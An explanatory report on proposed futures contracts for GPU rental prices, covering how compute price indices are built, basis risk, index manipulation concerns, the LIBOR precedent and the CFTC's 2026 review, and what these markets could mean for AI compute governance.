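# Would Futures Markets in Computing Power Help or Hinder the Governance of AI Compute?

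## What compute, compute governance and futures contracts are

Compute is the processing power that companies use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from chips called GPUs (graphics processing units), which are housed by the thousand in data centres. Many of the firms that need these chips rent them, usually by the GPU-hour, meaning one chip for one hour. Two American exchange companies, CME Group and Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), plan to list futures contracts on GPU rental prices, which would let firms fix next year's price today and let traders bet on it. Governments have also begun to govern AI by controlling these chips, a practice known as compute governance.

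Rising rents for AI chips have made the question urgent. Hardware usually loses value as newer models arrive, and Wayne Nelms, co-founder of the price-data startup Ornn, recalls that everyone used to ask him why the cost of compute would ever go up. But in May 2026 the news site Semafor reported that the hourly rent of Nvidia's Blackwell chip had doubled since February, and that the rent of the older H100 had risen 63% in a month, according to Ornn's data. When prices can rise this quickly, some people will want to insure against increases and others will want to bet on them.

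The *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), issued by the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), cites Federico Bandi's estimate that the chips in place at the end of 2025 supply between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion of computing a year, or 1.4% to 4% of US GDP. CME planned to start trading compute futures in October 2026, but the CFTC has extended its review twice, and the Chinese financial site 金融界, in *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026), expects no trades before early 2027.

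### How firms rent chips

The simplest way to rent a GPU is on demand. The customer pays by the hour and can stop at any time, but has no guarantee that a chip will be available tomorrow. Some providers also sell cheaper capacity that they can take back at short notice. They call this "spot" capacity, but from here on "spot" has its commodity-market meaning, where the spot price is the price of something for immediate use. Customers can also reserve chips for weeks or months. The largest customers sign private contracts that run for years, often before the data centre is built.

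The CFTC's preliminary understanding is that undisclosed two-party agreements carry most of the compute market's economic value. The hourly prices that anyone can look up online therefore cover only a minority of the market by value, and they may move quite differently from the prices in private contracts.

The sellers of compute are the hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and many smaller neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Crusoe, whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nexithon Technologies' *Hyperbolic's $30M Bet That GPU Capacity Becomes a Traded Market* (2026), an investment blog post, puts the number of providers above 300, each with a different hardware mix, network layout and minimum commitment. In the post's example, a team that wants 128 H100s for six weeks has to negotiate with several providers and then pays for capacity it may never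 use. The buyers are AI developers, from big laboratories to startups and university groups. Some companies both sell and buy compute. Google, for example, rents out chips, but Semafor also lists it among the firms hurt by rising compute prices.

The underlying problem is that owners finance chips over years, while a typical job runs for weeks. Somebody has to bear the risk that rents collapse in the meantime, and lenders prefer not to. According to *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan*, a commentary on US policy, neoclouds build a large cluster only once a big laboratory has committed to at least three years. They then borrow against that commitment to buy the chips and the power. When the site opens, there is almost never any capacity left for university laboratories or anyone else who cannot sign for years ahead.

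### Why governments reach for the chips

An AI model, its training data and its code are all files, and anyone who has a copy can make another at almost no cost. Chips can't be copied this way, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) built the standard case for compute governance on this difference.

Sastry and colleagues first argue that the data centres used to train advanced models are hard to hide, because training takes thousands of chips, often tens of thousands, with heavy cooling and a large power supply. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the 100-megawatt class existed in 2023. Access to chips is also easy to withhold. Whoever physically holds a chip can cut a user off, if necessary by unplugging it, and only one customer can use a chip at a time. Chips are easy to count, and their speed and memory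 are published. Finally, very few firms make them. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia designed over 90% of data-centre GPUs, Taiwan's TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML could build. A government with influence over any one of these companies therefore has influence over the whole chain.

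What can a government do with this? Sastry and colleagues name three uses: visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility means knowing who is developing powerful AI and on what scale. The main instrument in force is the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers to notify the European Commission once the computation used to train a model passes a set threshold. The United States had a similar reporting duty under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, but President Trump rescinded that order before the federal government published its *2025 AI Action Plan* in July 2025.

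Allocation means steering compute towards some people and purposes and away from others. An American example is the National AI Research Resource, a National Science Foundation programme that gives researchers access to computing, models and data from private companies. It was still a pilot in July 2025, when the White House recommended building a "lean and sustainable" permanent operation to follow it.

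Enforcement means being able to act when somebody breaks the rules, and the bluntest way is to deny them chips. The best-known example is US export controls on advanced chips for China. Chips can in principle be controlled because they are physical, but they can still be smuggled. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that smugglers and middlemen got at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced processors into China in the three months after Trump tightened the controls.

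Compute governance has limits even when the chips don't move. Sastry and colleagues concede that it works poorly for small deployments, since running a finished model can take far less hardware than training it, and that better algorithms can make any compute threshold less effective. They also warn that it could threaten privacy and concentrate power. They did not all agree on which of their proposed mechanisms would be desirable.

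### How a futures contract works

Futures grew out of farming. Suppose that in June a wheat farmer expects to harvest 5,000 bushels in September. The spot price, which is the price for immediate delivery, is $6 a bushel. The farmer would be content with $6 in September too, but the price may fall before then.

One remedy is a forward contract. In June, the farmer agrees to sell a miller 5,000 bushels in September at $6 a bushel. Both can now plan, but each depends on the other staying solvent, neither can easily get out, and no one else learns the price. The multi-year compute contract between a neocloud and an AI laboratory closely resembles a forward contract.

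A futures contract is a standardized forward traded on an exchange. For wheat, the exchange fixes the quantity, grade, delivery place and month, and traders negotiate only the price. The US Supreme Court described in *Merrill Lynch v. Curran* (1982) how nineteenth-century exchanges standardized terms until "the only variable was price", in a passage the CFTC quotes. Because every September contract is identical, a farmer who has sold one can cancel it at any time by buying another from a stranger.

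Traders can't count on strangers to pay what they owe, so a clearing house stands between them. It becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, and if one side defaults it still pays the other. To protect itself, it takes a deposit, called margin, from both sides and adjusts their accounts every day. Say the farmer sells one September contract at $6 a bushel and the price rises to $6.20 the next day. The farmer has lost 20 cents a bushel on the contract, so $1,000 leaves the margin account, and if the balance drops too low the farmer must top it up at once. The wheat in the field has gained about as much as the contract has lost, but the farmer can't use that gain to pay the clearing house in June, so even a sound hedge can run the farmer out of cash before the harvest.

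Suppose the farmer gets through to September and wheat has fallen to $5. The crop brings in $25,000 and the futures contract has earned $5,000, which makes $30,000, or $6 a bushel. Had wheat gone to $7, the crop would have brought $35,000 and the contract would have lost $5,000: again $30,000. If F is the futures price in June, S the price at which the contract settles in September and L the price the farmer's local buyer actually pays, then the farmer ends up with

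L + (F − S) = F + (L − S)

per bushel. When the local price equals the settlement price the bracket on the right is zero and the farmer gets exactly F. When the local buyer pays 30 cents less than the settlement price, the farmer gets 30 cents less than planned, and no futures contract will make it up. The chance that L and S drift apart is called basis risk. For compute, where an hour on the same model of chip costs different amounts depending on the provider, the region and the terms, it may well be the risk that matters most.

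The farmer is a hedger, someone who trades to shed a risk that already exists. So is the miller, who takes the other side of the trade. There are seldom enough millers on a given day, so speculators fill the gap. They own no wheat and want none, but think they know where the price is going. Their bets let hedgers trade when they need to and combine many private opinions into one public price, a process that economists call price discovery. Speculators alone are not enough, though. "Without commercial users, you don't have price discovery. You have gambling," wrote Semafor's columnist, who argued that oil futures work because drillers, refiners and shippers use them too.

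When the contract expires, it settles either physically or in cash. In physical settlement, the seller delivers wheat to an approved warehouse. In cash settlement, one side pays the other the difference between the agreed price and a published index. The CFTC expects most compute contracts to settle in cash at first, because delivering chip time poses practical problems that nobody has yet solved at scale.

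### From wheat to GPU-hours

In compute markets, a neocloud is like the farmer because it risks losing revenue if rental prices fall, while an AI startup, like the miller, risks having to pay more if they rise. Private hedges against these risks already exist. In November 2026 Hyperbolic, a platform that resells idle GPU capacity, bought a customised option directly from another firm, rather than through an exchange, to protect $5 million of rental revenue from Nvidia chips (Bulusu, *Hyperbolic executes first customised OTC option*, 2026).

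Unlike wheat, compute can't be stored. An unused GPU-hour is lost, which makes compute more like electricity. Wheat also has official grades, while GPU-hours can differ even when the chip is the same. An hour on an H100 in a fast, well-connected cluster is a different good from an hour on a lone H100 with a slow connection. The CFTC's preliminary view is that compute may not yet have the interchangeability, standard terms or trading volume that commodity futures usually depend on.

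The form of settlement matters a great deal for governance. Cash-settled contracts deliver money rather than access to chips, so a trader could hold a thousand of them and still be unable to run a single calculation. Trading them does not itself change data centres, their customer lists or export licences. A cash-settled market can therefore help or harm compute governance only indirectly, through the prices it publishes, the records it generates, and what it encourages people to build, borrow and lobby for. With physical settlement, by contrast, a stranger could end up with the chip time itself.

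### The White House's case for a compute market

In the passage on open models in its July 2025 Action Plan, the US government proposed to give startups and academics access to large-scale compute by "improving the financial market for compute". In its view, a company that wants a lot of compute must often sign a long contract with a hyperscaler, which most academics and many startups cannot afford. It argued that America had solved this problem for other goods with spot and forward markets, and could do the same for compute with help from industry, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the White House science office and the research-resource pilot. The passage does not mention futures, but the CFTC cites it as part of the background to its inquiry.

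A futures contract fixes a price but doesn't reserve any chips, so a startup with a perfect hedge still needs a supplier. *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan* calls the mechanism by which futures would improve access "a black box but an intriguing one". The most plausible explanation involves lenders. If a neocloud could insure itself against a fall in rental prices, a bank might finance its data centre without first requiring a three-year commitment from a giant customer, and some of the capacity would then be free for shorter rentals. Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, makes a version of this argument, and Kutler (2026), in *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?*, quotes him on how hedging would lower the cost of capital and help America compete with China. Wilson has a financial interest here, because DRW has invested in Silicon Data, whose price indices CME intends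 to use. The lending argument is still reasonable, but it promises only cheaper finance for neoclouds, and better access for their customers is a hoped-for consequence.

The same Action Plan also backs export controls and monitoring where American chips go, so it evidently treats making compute easier to trade as compatible with watching it more closely.

Regulators see very little of the compute market today. No rule requires anyone to report a deal, as the compliance specialist Ty Greenberg points out in a passage Kutler quotes. A working futures market would at least publish a daily estimate, from people with money at stake, of what compute will cost months ahead. Bandi expects it "to aggregate and reveal information about the future of the AI economy". Monitoring might also improve. Exchanges must watch their own markets for manipulation, and the CFTC has asked whether they should also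 need information-sharing arrangements with every provider whose prices feed an index. Such a requirement would give an official body a regular view of the physical market, which it now lacks.

The worries concern evasion, bubbles and concentration. Once chip time is a standard good that is easy to resell, buyers barred by export rules may find it easier to get, and the CFTC has asked whether compute markets raise special money-laundering and customer-identity concerns. Easy hedging could also support more debt than the data centres will ever earn back, and speculators could push prices up and then down faster than builders can respond. The companies that own most of the chips would be best placed to move the price on which everyone else's contracts settle. Wilson himself has observed that hyperscalers benefit from opaque pricing, so they may prefer to stay out of the market, in which case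 regulators would learn little from it about the firms that matter most.

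## How GPU rental price indices are built and what they miss

The futures that CME and ICE plan to list will settle in cash, so the final payment on each contract will depend on a price index published by a private company. If that index reflects only a small or unusual part of the market rather than what firms actually pay for chips, neoclouds and other hedgers will keep much of their basis risk, and governments that use the index may draw the wrong conclusions about who can afford compute.

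### From asking prices to a published number

CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026) explains in unusual detail how a GPU rental price index is calculated. The London index company drafted it in July 2026 for an index that could support perpetual futures, which are futures-like contracts with no expiry date. The company's oversight body had not approved the draft, but it shows the choices that any index builder has to make.

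Building an index starts with choosing what to price. CF Benchmarks' draft uses the hourly dollar price of renting a single Nvidia H100 SXM on demand. The SXM version is made for servers with very fast links between chips, and is faster than the version that plugs into an ordinary card slot. Software collects asking prices from the machine-readable feeds of 15 providers, including Lambda and Nebius. The draft excludes hyperscalers.

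The company then removes duplicate listings of the same machine, drops any price older than 24 hours, and converts the price of a multi-chip server into a price per chip. To catch errors, it temporarily excludes a provider if its average price jumps by more than 33% from its last accepted figure or is more than 60% away from the median provider's. When fewer than five providers remain, the company republishes the previous value.

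The index is a weighted average of the prices that remain:

index = (w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

The index is a weighted average of quoted prices. All quotes start with equal weight, but no provider may account for more than 25% of the total weight. Suppose a large marketplace supplies 60 of 100 quotes, all at $2, and four other providers supply ten quotes each at $3. The plain average is $2.40. The cap cuts the marketplace's share from 60% to 25%, which by itself raises the index by 35 cents, to 0.25 × $2 + 0.75 × $3 = $2.75.

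CF Benchmarks would publish its index every hour, without smoothing over several days, so that traders can reproduce it. The index needs few adjustments because it covers a narrow product. Other index builders include many kinds of rental and correct for the differences. For instance, if clusters with fast networks rent for 30 cents more than similar clusters without them, the builder can subtract 30 cents before averaging. The builder can adjust for region and contract length in the same way. This brings in more data, but every correction is an estimate, and outsiders can't check it unless they know how the builder made it.

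### Asking prices, trades and invoices

The companies behind the planned futures use different price data. In its launch announcement, Silicon Data (2025) said that its H100 index used 3.5 million prices from various rental platforms, standardised across the chip's many configurations. According to CME Group's product page, *Compute Futures*, the two Silicon Data indices behind the exchange's contracts measure only hourly on-demand rents at neoclouds.

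Ornn, ICE's partner, uses completed trades. ICE's announcement, in Markets Media's *ICE, Ornn to Offer GPU Compute Futures* (2026), describes the Ornn Compute Price Index as the first compute index to draw only on "printed transactions", or recorded trades. A trade price is better evidence than an asking price because a customer paid it, but trades are scarcer. It also matters where they take place, since Ornn runs its own compute exchange, as co-founder Wayne Nelms explained in an interview with theCUBE, a technology broadcaster.

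Compute Desk, a startup that raised $45 million in November 2026, works from private rental records. Brett Harrison, whose company Architect Financial Technologies plans futures on its index, told the AI news site Transformer that Compute Desk takes rental transactions from cloud providers, adjusts them for configuration and location, and converts them to a common anchor, such as the hourly rate for a rental in one year's time. He said it also looks at offer prices. Nexithon Technologies' *Compute Desk Wants to Give GPU Hours a Price Tape* (2026) describes the reference prices as coming from executed term contracts, down to the invoice, which doesn't quite fit with the use of offers. On either account, Compute Desk covers some of the longer commitments that an on-demand index leaves out.

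| Index | Raw data | Kind of rental | Planned contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data H100 and B200 | Prices from rental platforms | On demand, neoclouds only | CME futures |
| Ornn Compute Price Index | Completed trades | Spot | ICE futures |
| Compute Desk | Private rental records and invoices, with some offers | Mainly term contracts | Futures on Architect and Nodal Exchange |
| CF Benchmarks draft | Asking prices from 15 providers | On demand, no hyperscalers | Perpetual futures |

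In its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the research firm SemiAnalysis does the opposite of CME and gives hyperscalers, the largest sellers, more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces. Its H100 index also blends in surveys of contract prices.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of neocloud transactions with a sample of advertised rates in mid-October 2026. The transaction index stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median advertised rate, from 36 listings by 34 providers, was $3.53. The advertised rate was 79 cents, or 29%, higher, a difference of about $577 on a CME-sized contract of 730 GPU-hours. Discounts and a different mix of providers may each explain some of the gap.

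Including the hyperscalers makes the price range much wider. *AquiLLM* (2026), a study of AI research assistants, collected list prices in September 2026 to estimate its own hardware costs. Specialist clouds charged about $2 to $3.50 an hour for an H100. Microsoft's Azure charged $6.98, and Amazon rented H100s only in groups of eight, at $55.04 an hour, or $6.88 per chip. A firm that rents from Azure or Amazon and hedges with CME's contract would therefore be relying on two quite different prices to move together.

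### Identical chips that perform differently

Even a perfect average of GPU rents would combine prices for chips that perform differently. Transformer cites research by Silicon Data that found the performance of rented Nvidia data-centre GPUs can vary by as much as 38% in real-world conditions. If that means the slowest chip does 62% of the work of the fastest, a customer who rents the slowest at $2.74 an hour pays the equivalent of $4.42 for an hour of the fastest chip's work.

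The 38% is a maximum, so it is a poor guide to what a typical customer should expect. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022) gives a better idea, although it covers older chips in research centres rather than rented ones. It tested a range of applications on more than 90% of the GPUs in five large American computing clusters and collected over 18,800 hours of data. Within each cluster the chips were the same model from the same vendor, but performance still varied by 8% on average and by 22% at most, and a few outliers ran 1.5 times slower than the median chip. The paper attributes such differences to manufacturing variation and to how each chip manages its power.

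A buyer of thousands of chips can expect much of the luck in which chips they get to average out. Differences between providers, such as poor cooling or a congested network, won't average out for a customer who rents everything from one provider. Compute Desk's answer is to test and grade whole clusters before the buyer receives working chips under a contract, but a contract settled in cash against an average rent involves no such test.

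A GPU-hour also measures time rather than work. *Agora* (2025) examined 321 ways of running AI models on the same server with eight B200 chips. All would have cost the same per hour, but their use of memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory, differed by a factor of up to 45, and their use of the chips' main arithmetic units by a factor of up to 25. Part of the spread came from servers that sat idle for much of the rental. *Agora* proposes charging customers for what they consume instead. This matters for compute governance because training thresholds are set by the number of calculations, and the number of GPU-hours rented gives only a rough ceiling on that.

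### Private contracts and the coverage gap

The CFTC understands that private agreements account for most of this market's value. CME's indices exclude hyperscalers and all neocloud contracts longer than on-demand rentals. Compute Desk's records cover more, but Transformer points out that they come from independent neoclouds and exclude the biggest AI companies' one-off deals. Those companies also increasingly build their own data centres, for which there is no rental price.

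Contracts worth $800 billion a year go to data centres, according to Transformer. This is within Bandi's estimated range for the value of a year's computing. Some of these are long private contracts, and an index of on-demand prices leaves out their rents.

This gap matters because public and private prices can move differently, as they did early in 2026. SemiAnalysis' price history shows H100s renting on demand for $2.20 to $3.00 an hour in January, while contract rates ran from $1.50 to $2.05. By March, on-demand H100s had sold out and contract rates had risen by about a third, to between $2.00 and $2.70. Over the same two months, SemiAnalysis' composite index fell from $2.82 to $2.80. A startup that had hedged its contract renewal with a future on such an index would have collected nothing, even as its rent rose by about a third.

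This is only one episode, and an index of term contracts might well have shown it, but those contract prices are hard to collect. SemiAnalysis polls neoclouds and buyers for its separate index of one-year H100 rentals. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares trying to rent a cluster with trying to buy drugs.

Harrison replies that no futures market is perfect and that hedging some of the volatility is still worthwhile. A small public market can price a large private one. Much of the world's oil is sold under private contracts that tie the price to a public benchmark, and compute contracts could do the same. Nexithon Technologies expects Compute Desk's index to become much more important if lenders start writing it into loan agreements. But if a few public rentals set the price for billions of dollars of private contracts, tampering with those rentals becomes more profitable.

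### How a supplier could move an index

Each CME contract covers 730 GPU-hours, roughly one chip for a month, so a one-cent change in the index is worth $7.30. A trader who has bought 10,000 contracts gains a good deal if the index settles just five cents higher:

$0.05 × 730 × 10,000 = $365,000

Under the CF Benchmarks draft, a provider whose quotes carry a tenth of the weight could raise the index by five cents by raising its asking price by 50 cents, say from $3.00 to $3.50. That 17% increase is well within the 33% test for sudden jumps, which CF Benchmarks designed to catch pricing errors. The provider might lose some customers while the higher price stands, but it would lose none if its chips were already sold out. An exchange can make this manipulation more expensive by settling contracts on the index's average over many days, since the provider then has to hold the higher price for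 longer.

An index of completed trades prevents this method, but the CFTC names others in its request for comment. A supplier could move its capacity onto or away from a venue whose trades feed the index, or could make or refuse trades at key moments. In a thin market, two cooperating firms could also rent chips from each other at a high price. They would get their money back, minus fees, and the index would record a genuine payment.

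Discounts hidden by bundling are harder to catch. David Wender, a former trader who now works at the startup Symmetric Research, told Transformer that a cloud provider could report a high price for its GPUs while secretly discounting storage or another bundled service. Suppose a customer pays $3.00 an hour for a package in which storage is normally worth 20 cents. If the provider invoices $3.00 for the GPU and nothing for storage, the recorded GPU price rises from $2.80 to $3.00, although the customer's bill hasn't changed. Someone might notice the free storage on the full invoice, but not from the GPU price alone. The provider can profit from this without holding any futures, because a higher published price supports the value of its chips and the loans it has raised against them.

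Kristin Johnson, a former CFTC commissioner, told Transformer that the agency has no authority to supervise the technology firms that supply these markets. It can punish manipulation after the fact, as it did with the banks in the LIBOR scandal, but exchanges and index companies would do most of the routine checking.

### LIBOR and the benchmark principles

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was for decades the most widely used interest rate in finance. Every day a panel of large banks stated the rate at which each believed it could borrow from other banks. The administrator threw out the highest and lowest rates and averaged the rest, and loans and derivatives worth hundreds of trillions of dollars depended on the result. Traders at Barclays and other banks asked the colleagues who submitted the rates to raise or lower them to benefit the traders' positions. During the financial crisis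 Barclays also submitted rates that were too low, to look healthier than it was. In June 2012 American and British authorities made Barclays pay about $450 million, and penalties against other banks followed.

The scheme worked because the banks' answers had few actual loans behind them. GPU asking prices are sturdier than that in normal times, since anyone can test an offer by accepting it. When the chips have sold out, as on-demand H100s had by February 2026, nobody can accept the offer, and the asking price becomes a supplier's opinion, much like a LIBOR submission. People in the data business have noticed the resemblance. The summary of Wong and Graham (2026), in *GPU compute derivatives are put to the test*, has "interest rates and onions of the past" haunting the new index market. (The US Congress banned onion futures in 1958 after two traders had cornered the market.)

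In July 2013, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the association of the world's securities regulators, responded to the LIBOR scandal by issuing its *Principles for Financial Benchmarks*. Under the 19 principles, index companies should base a benchmark on real transactions between independent parties where possible, publish their method, control conflicts of interest and submit to audits. They should also consider the size of the underlying market relative to the volume of trading that refers to the benchmark. The principles are voluntary, but the European Union turned similar rules into law with its Benchmarks Regulation (BMR), and the United Kingdom kept its own version after Brexit.

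The clearest claim to meet these standards concerns Compute Desk's index, which *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on measuring computing power, describes as compliant with both IOSCO's principles and the BMR. The CF Benchmarks draft commits the company to following the British regulation whenever it changes its method. Index companies declare their own compliance with IOSCO's principles, sometimes with an auditor's report, and IOSCO doesn't certify them. A company could follow every rule on conflicts and audits and still have very few rentals to average if the market is small.

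### Proposals for a standard compute unit

Each index described so far needs a separate series for each chip, because an H100 hour and a B200 hour are different goods. This splits an already small market, and each series will become less useful as its chip becomes obsolete. Several companies have therefore proposed a standard compute unit, which would convert every chip into a common measure, just as dealers price ores by the metal they contain.

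The simplest standard unit of compute is based on one chip. Li and colleagues report that CME and Silicon Data announced such a unit in May 2026. It equals one H100 running for one hour at 16-bit precision, a common number format in AI, and fixed coefficients convert other chips into it. CME still plans separate contracts for the H100 and the B200. In China, DataCanvas already bills customers in a unit called "one degree of compute", defined as 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second for one hour.

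A Chinese price index now uses a unit of this kind too. Shanghai Metals Market's *Launch of the "SMM Computing Power Rental Composite Price Index"* (2026) describes a daily figure in yuan that converts Nvidia's H100, A100, H20 and RTX 4090 and Huawei's Ascend 910B into H100 equivalents. In Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026), the company's chief analyst for computing power says it created the index because deals were scattered, hardware specifications were inconsistent and transaction prices were opaque.

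Fixed coefficients cannot compare chips accurately because one chip's advantage over another varies with the task. A chip with a large memory may be much better at running a big model but only slightly better at training a small one. Carl Anthony, Wender's partner at Symmetric Research, told Transformer that the value of a data centre depends on its whole "computing fabric", which includes memory, networking, cooling, location and software. Symmetric's unit, designed for valuing chips as loan collateral, accounts for the mix of tasks, energy use and the losses that occur when many chips work together. Li and colleagues object that the company has not published its formula for those losses. According to the software vendor Trading Technologies (2026), ICE has planned a contract based on another index, the startup NativX's COIL, which adjusts for energy.

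Li and colleagues propose a unit for the computing power a machine actually delivers, which starts from a chip's specifications and corrects for the network, overheating, faults and competing users while the machine runs. They tried it on only ten servers in Shanghai, and they work for a company with its own computing network to promote. Still, their comparison shows how unsettled the conversions between chips are. They rated the same chips against the H100 twice, once from the makers' data sheets and once by calibrating against practical results. The two ratings differed by 74% for AMD's MI300X and by 31% for Huawei's Ascend 910B. An official adding up a country's computing power, or comparing China's with America's, would have to choose between the same two sets of ratings.

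## The contracts on offer and the regulator's review

CME hoped to open trading in two GPU rental futures on 5 October 2026. Two months later it still can't, because the CFTC doubts that anyone measures GPU rents well enough to settle a contract on them. Kalshi, an American prediction market, already offers event contracts on GPU rents, and perpetual futures on them already trade offshore.

### CME's two contracts

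CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), a notice to traders, sets out the terms. One contract tracks the rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip, and the other tracks the rental price of the newer B200. Their terms are otherwise identical. Both would trade on the New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX), a CME exchange best known for oil and gas.

Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours. Traders quote a price per GPU-hour in one-cent steps, and each step changes the contract's value by $7.30. At $2.50 an hour, a contract covers $1,825 of rent, so even a modest data centre would need thousands of them. NYMEX would list a separate contract for each of the next 36 months, matching the three-year customer commitments that neoclouds commonly seek before they build. To protect a year's rent on 1,000 chips, a neocloud would sell 1,000 contracts for each of twelve months.

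Trading in a month's contract stops on that month's last business day, and the contract then settles in cash. Over its life the buyer gains

(S − F) × 730 × N

where F is the price at which the buyer bought, S is the final settlement price, which comes from Silicon Data's daily index, and N is the number of contracts. The seller gains the same sum with the sign reversed. Because of the daily margin adjustments, little of this money moves on the last day.

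Much depends on how NYMEX calculates S. CME's notice gives no formula and refers traders to two chapters of the exchange's rulebook. Suppose the index stands at $2.50 on 20 of a month's 21 business days and jumps to $3.00 on the last. If S is the month's average, about $2.52, a firm that had sold 1,000 contracts at $2.50 would lose about $17,000. If S is the last day's price, the firm would lose $365,000. An average suits a neocloud better because neoclouds collect rent all month.

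The exchange's fees would be small. A customer who isn't a member would pay $5.50 per contract to trade on screen and $1.35 at settlement, together slightly less than the value of a one-cent move in the price. Two firms could also negotiate a trade of five or more contracts in private, as long as they report it within 15 minutes, which would give the exchange a record of it. Five contracts at $2.50 come to about $9,000 of rent, so almost any commercial hedge would be large enough to qualify.

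### A hedge in numbers

Suppose a neocloud rents out 1,000 H100s at $2.50 an hour and worries that rents will fall by March, so it sells 1,000 March contracts at $2.50. In March the index settles at $2.00, but the neocloud's own rent has dropped further, to $1.80, perhaps because a competitor opened a faster cluster in the same region.

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on the futures | ($2.50 − $2.00) × 730 × 1,000 | $365,000 |
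| Lost rent | ($2.50 − $1.80) × 730 × 1,000 | −$511,000 |
| Left uncovered | | −$146,000 |

The missing $146,000 is basis risk, and it equals the 20-cent gap between the neocloud's rent and the index multiplied by 730,000 GPU-hours. The neocloud receives $2.30 per GPU-hour, of which $1.80 is rent and 50 cents comes from the futures. That is less than the $2.50 it wanted, but much better than the $1.80 in rent alone.

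The same gap can hurt the neocloud when prices rise. If the index rose to $3.00 but the neocloud's rent rose only to $2.70, the neocloud would lose $365,000 on the futures and collect $146,000 more in rent, leaving it $219,000 worse off for the month.

A neocloud that knows its rent swings more than the index can sell more contracts. In the first example, its rent fell 1.4 times as far as the index, so 1,400 contracts would have earned the missing $511,000. But the neocloud has to guess that ratio in advance. If prices had risen instead, 1,400 contracts would have lost $511,000, and the extra 400 would have looked like a losing bet.

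Futures on an hourly price also don't cover the income lost when machines sit idle. If a tenth of the chips were idle in March, the neocloud would lose another $131,400 (73,000 hours at $1.80). Chips are most likely to be idle when demand is weak and rents are falling, so a lender who sees "hedged" in a loan application should ask what happens to the loan if the customers leave.

### Rival contracts

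CME has several competitors, and most of them are waiting too.

| Venue | Price behind the contract | Form | Trading in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CME (NYMEX) | Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indices | Monthly futures, settled in cash | No, under CFTC review |
| ICE, with Ornn | Ornn Compute Price Index | Futures, settled in cash | No |
| Nodal Exchange, with Compute Desk | Compute Desk's reference prices | Futures | No |
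| Architect, with Compute Desk | Compute Desk's reference prices | Futures | No |
| Architect's AX exchange in Bermuda | GPU and memory-chip rental rates, with Ornn as index provider | Perpetual futures | Yes |
| Kalshi | GPU rents | Event contracts | Yes |

The Bermuda contracts come from Architect Financial Technologies, which also plans futures on Compute Desk's index. Spheron, a GPU cloud company, says on its blog that they were already trading when CME announced its own. *The Basis of Intelligence* (2026), a client note from the law firm Cahill, also reports that perpetual contracts were trading offshore at the end of August, when no American exchange yet had compute futures. By then, fund companies had also applied to launch exchange-traded funds that would hold such futures, which would let anyone with a brokerage account bet on GPU rents.

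An event contract pays a fixed sum if something happens and nothing if it doesn't. For example, one might pay $1 if the H100 index ends March below $2.20. A neocloud that bought 365,000 of them as insurance would collect $365,000 whether the index ended at $2.19 or $1.50. At $2.21 it would collect nothing, even if the rent it charges had fallen by 30 cents. Event contracts are therefore good for betting on a forecast but a poor fit for a business whose losses grow with every cent the rent falls.

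Perpetual futures track the price more closely. They never expire, so the venue uses regular payments between traders to keep them near the index. Buyers pay sellers when the perpetual trades above the index, which discourages buying until the gap closes, and sellers pay buyers when it trades below. A neocloud can hold one for as long as it has chips to rent, without replacing an expiring contract every month, but it cannot know in advance what the payments will total. Because a perpetual isn't tied to a date, its price is also a poor guide to what traders think an H100 will cost next March. An official who wants a forecast of compute prices would need the dated contracts, which don't trade yet.

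### The test for manipulation

An American exchange can list a new contract either by certifying to the CFTC that the contract complies with the law or by asking the CFTC to approve it. Either way, the contract must satisfy the Core Principles that Congress wrote for exchanges, one of which bars an exchange from listing any contract that is readily susceptible to manipulation.

The test for a cash-settled contract is mostly about the settlement price. The CFTC's guidance requires a price that is reliable, acceptable to the trade, publicly available and timely. The price must also come from a market that is liquid enough and hard to manipulate. Silicon Data publishes its indices daily, so timeliness should be easy to show. Reliability and liquidity are much harder to show because an on-demand index covers so little of the market.

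A rough calculation shows why the regulator has to worry that a trader with a large position could profit by manipulating the index. Suppose trades covering 50,000 GPU-hours a day feed the index, and the contract settles on its average over 21 business days. To raise that average by five cents, a manipulator has to overpay by $2,500 a day, or $52,500 over the month. A trader holding 10,000 contracts gains $365,000 from the increase, for a net profit of $312,500, while a trader holding 1,000 contracts gains only $36,500 and loses $16,000 overall.

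Capping how many contracts one trader may hold can protect a contract even when its index is fairly thin. Exchanges usually base these position limits on deliverable supply, the amount of the commodity that sellers could bring to market. The CFTC has asked how to estimate this for compute. An H100 that a laboratory has reserved for three years is unavailable to others, so by that definition deliverable supply came close to zero in early 2026, when on-demand H100s sold out.

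Another Core Principle makes the exchange responsible for monitoring its own market to prevent manipulation. An exchange can compare suspicious trades in oil or wheat futures with inventories, shipments and a long price history, but for GPU rental prices it would depend on what cloud providers and index companies agree to share.

### What the CFTC asked

On 21 August 2026, ten days after CME announced its contracts, the CFTC published its request for comment on how exchanges should apply existing law to compute. The request proposed no new rules, as Larsen, Littman and colleagues (2026) told their law firm's clients in *Great Question. Let's Break It Down*. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2026) gave the deadline for replies as 20 October.

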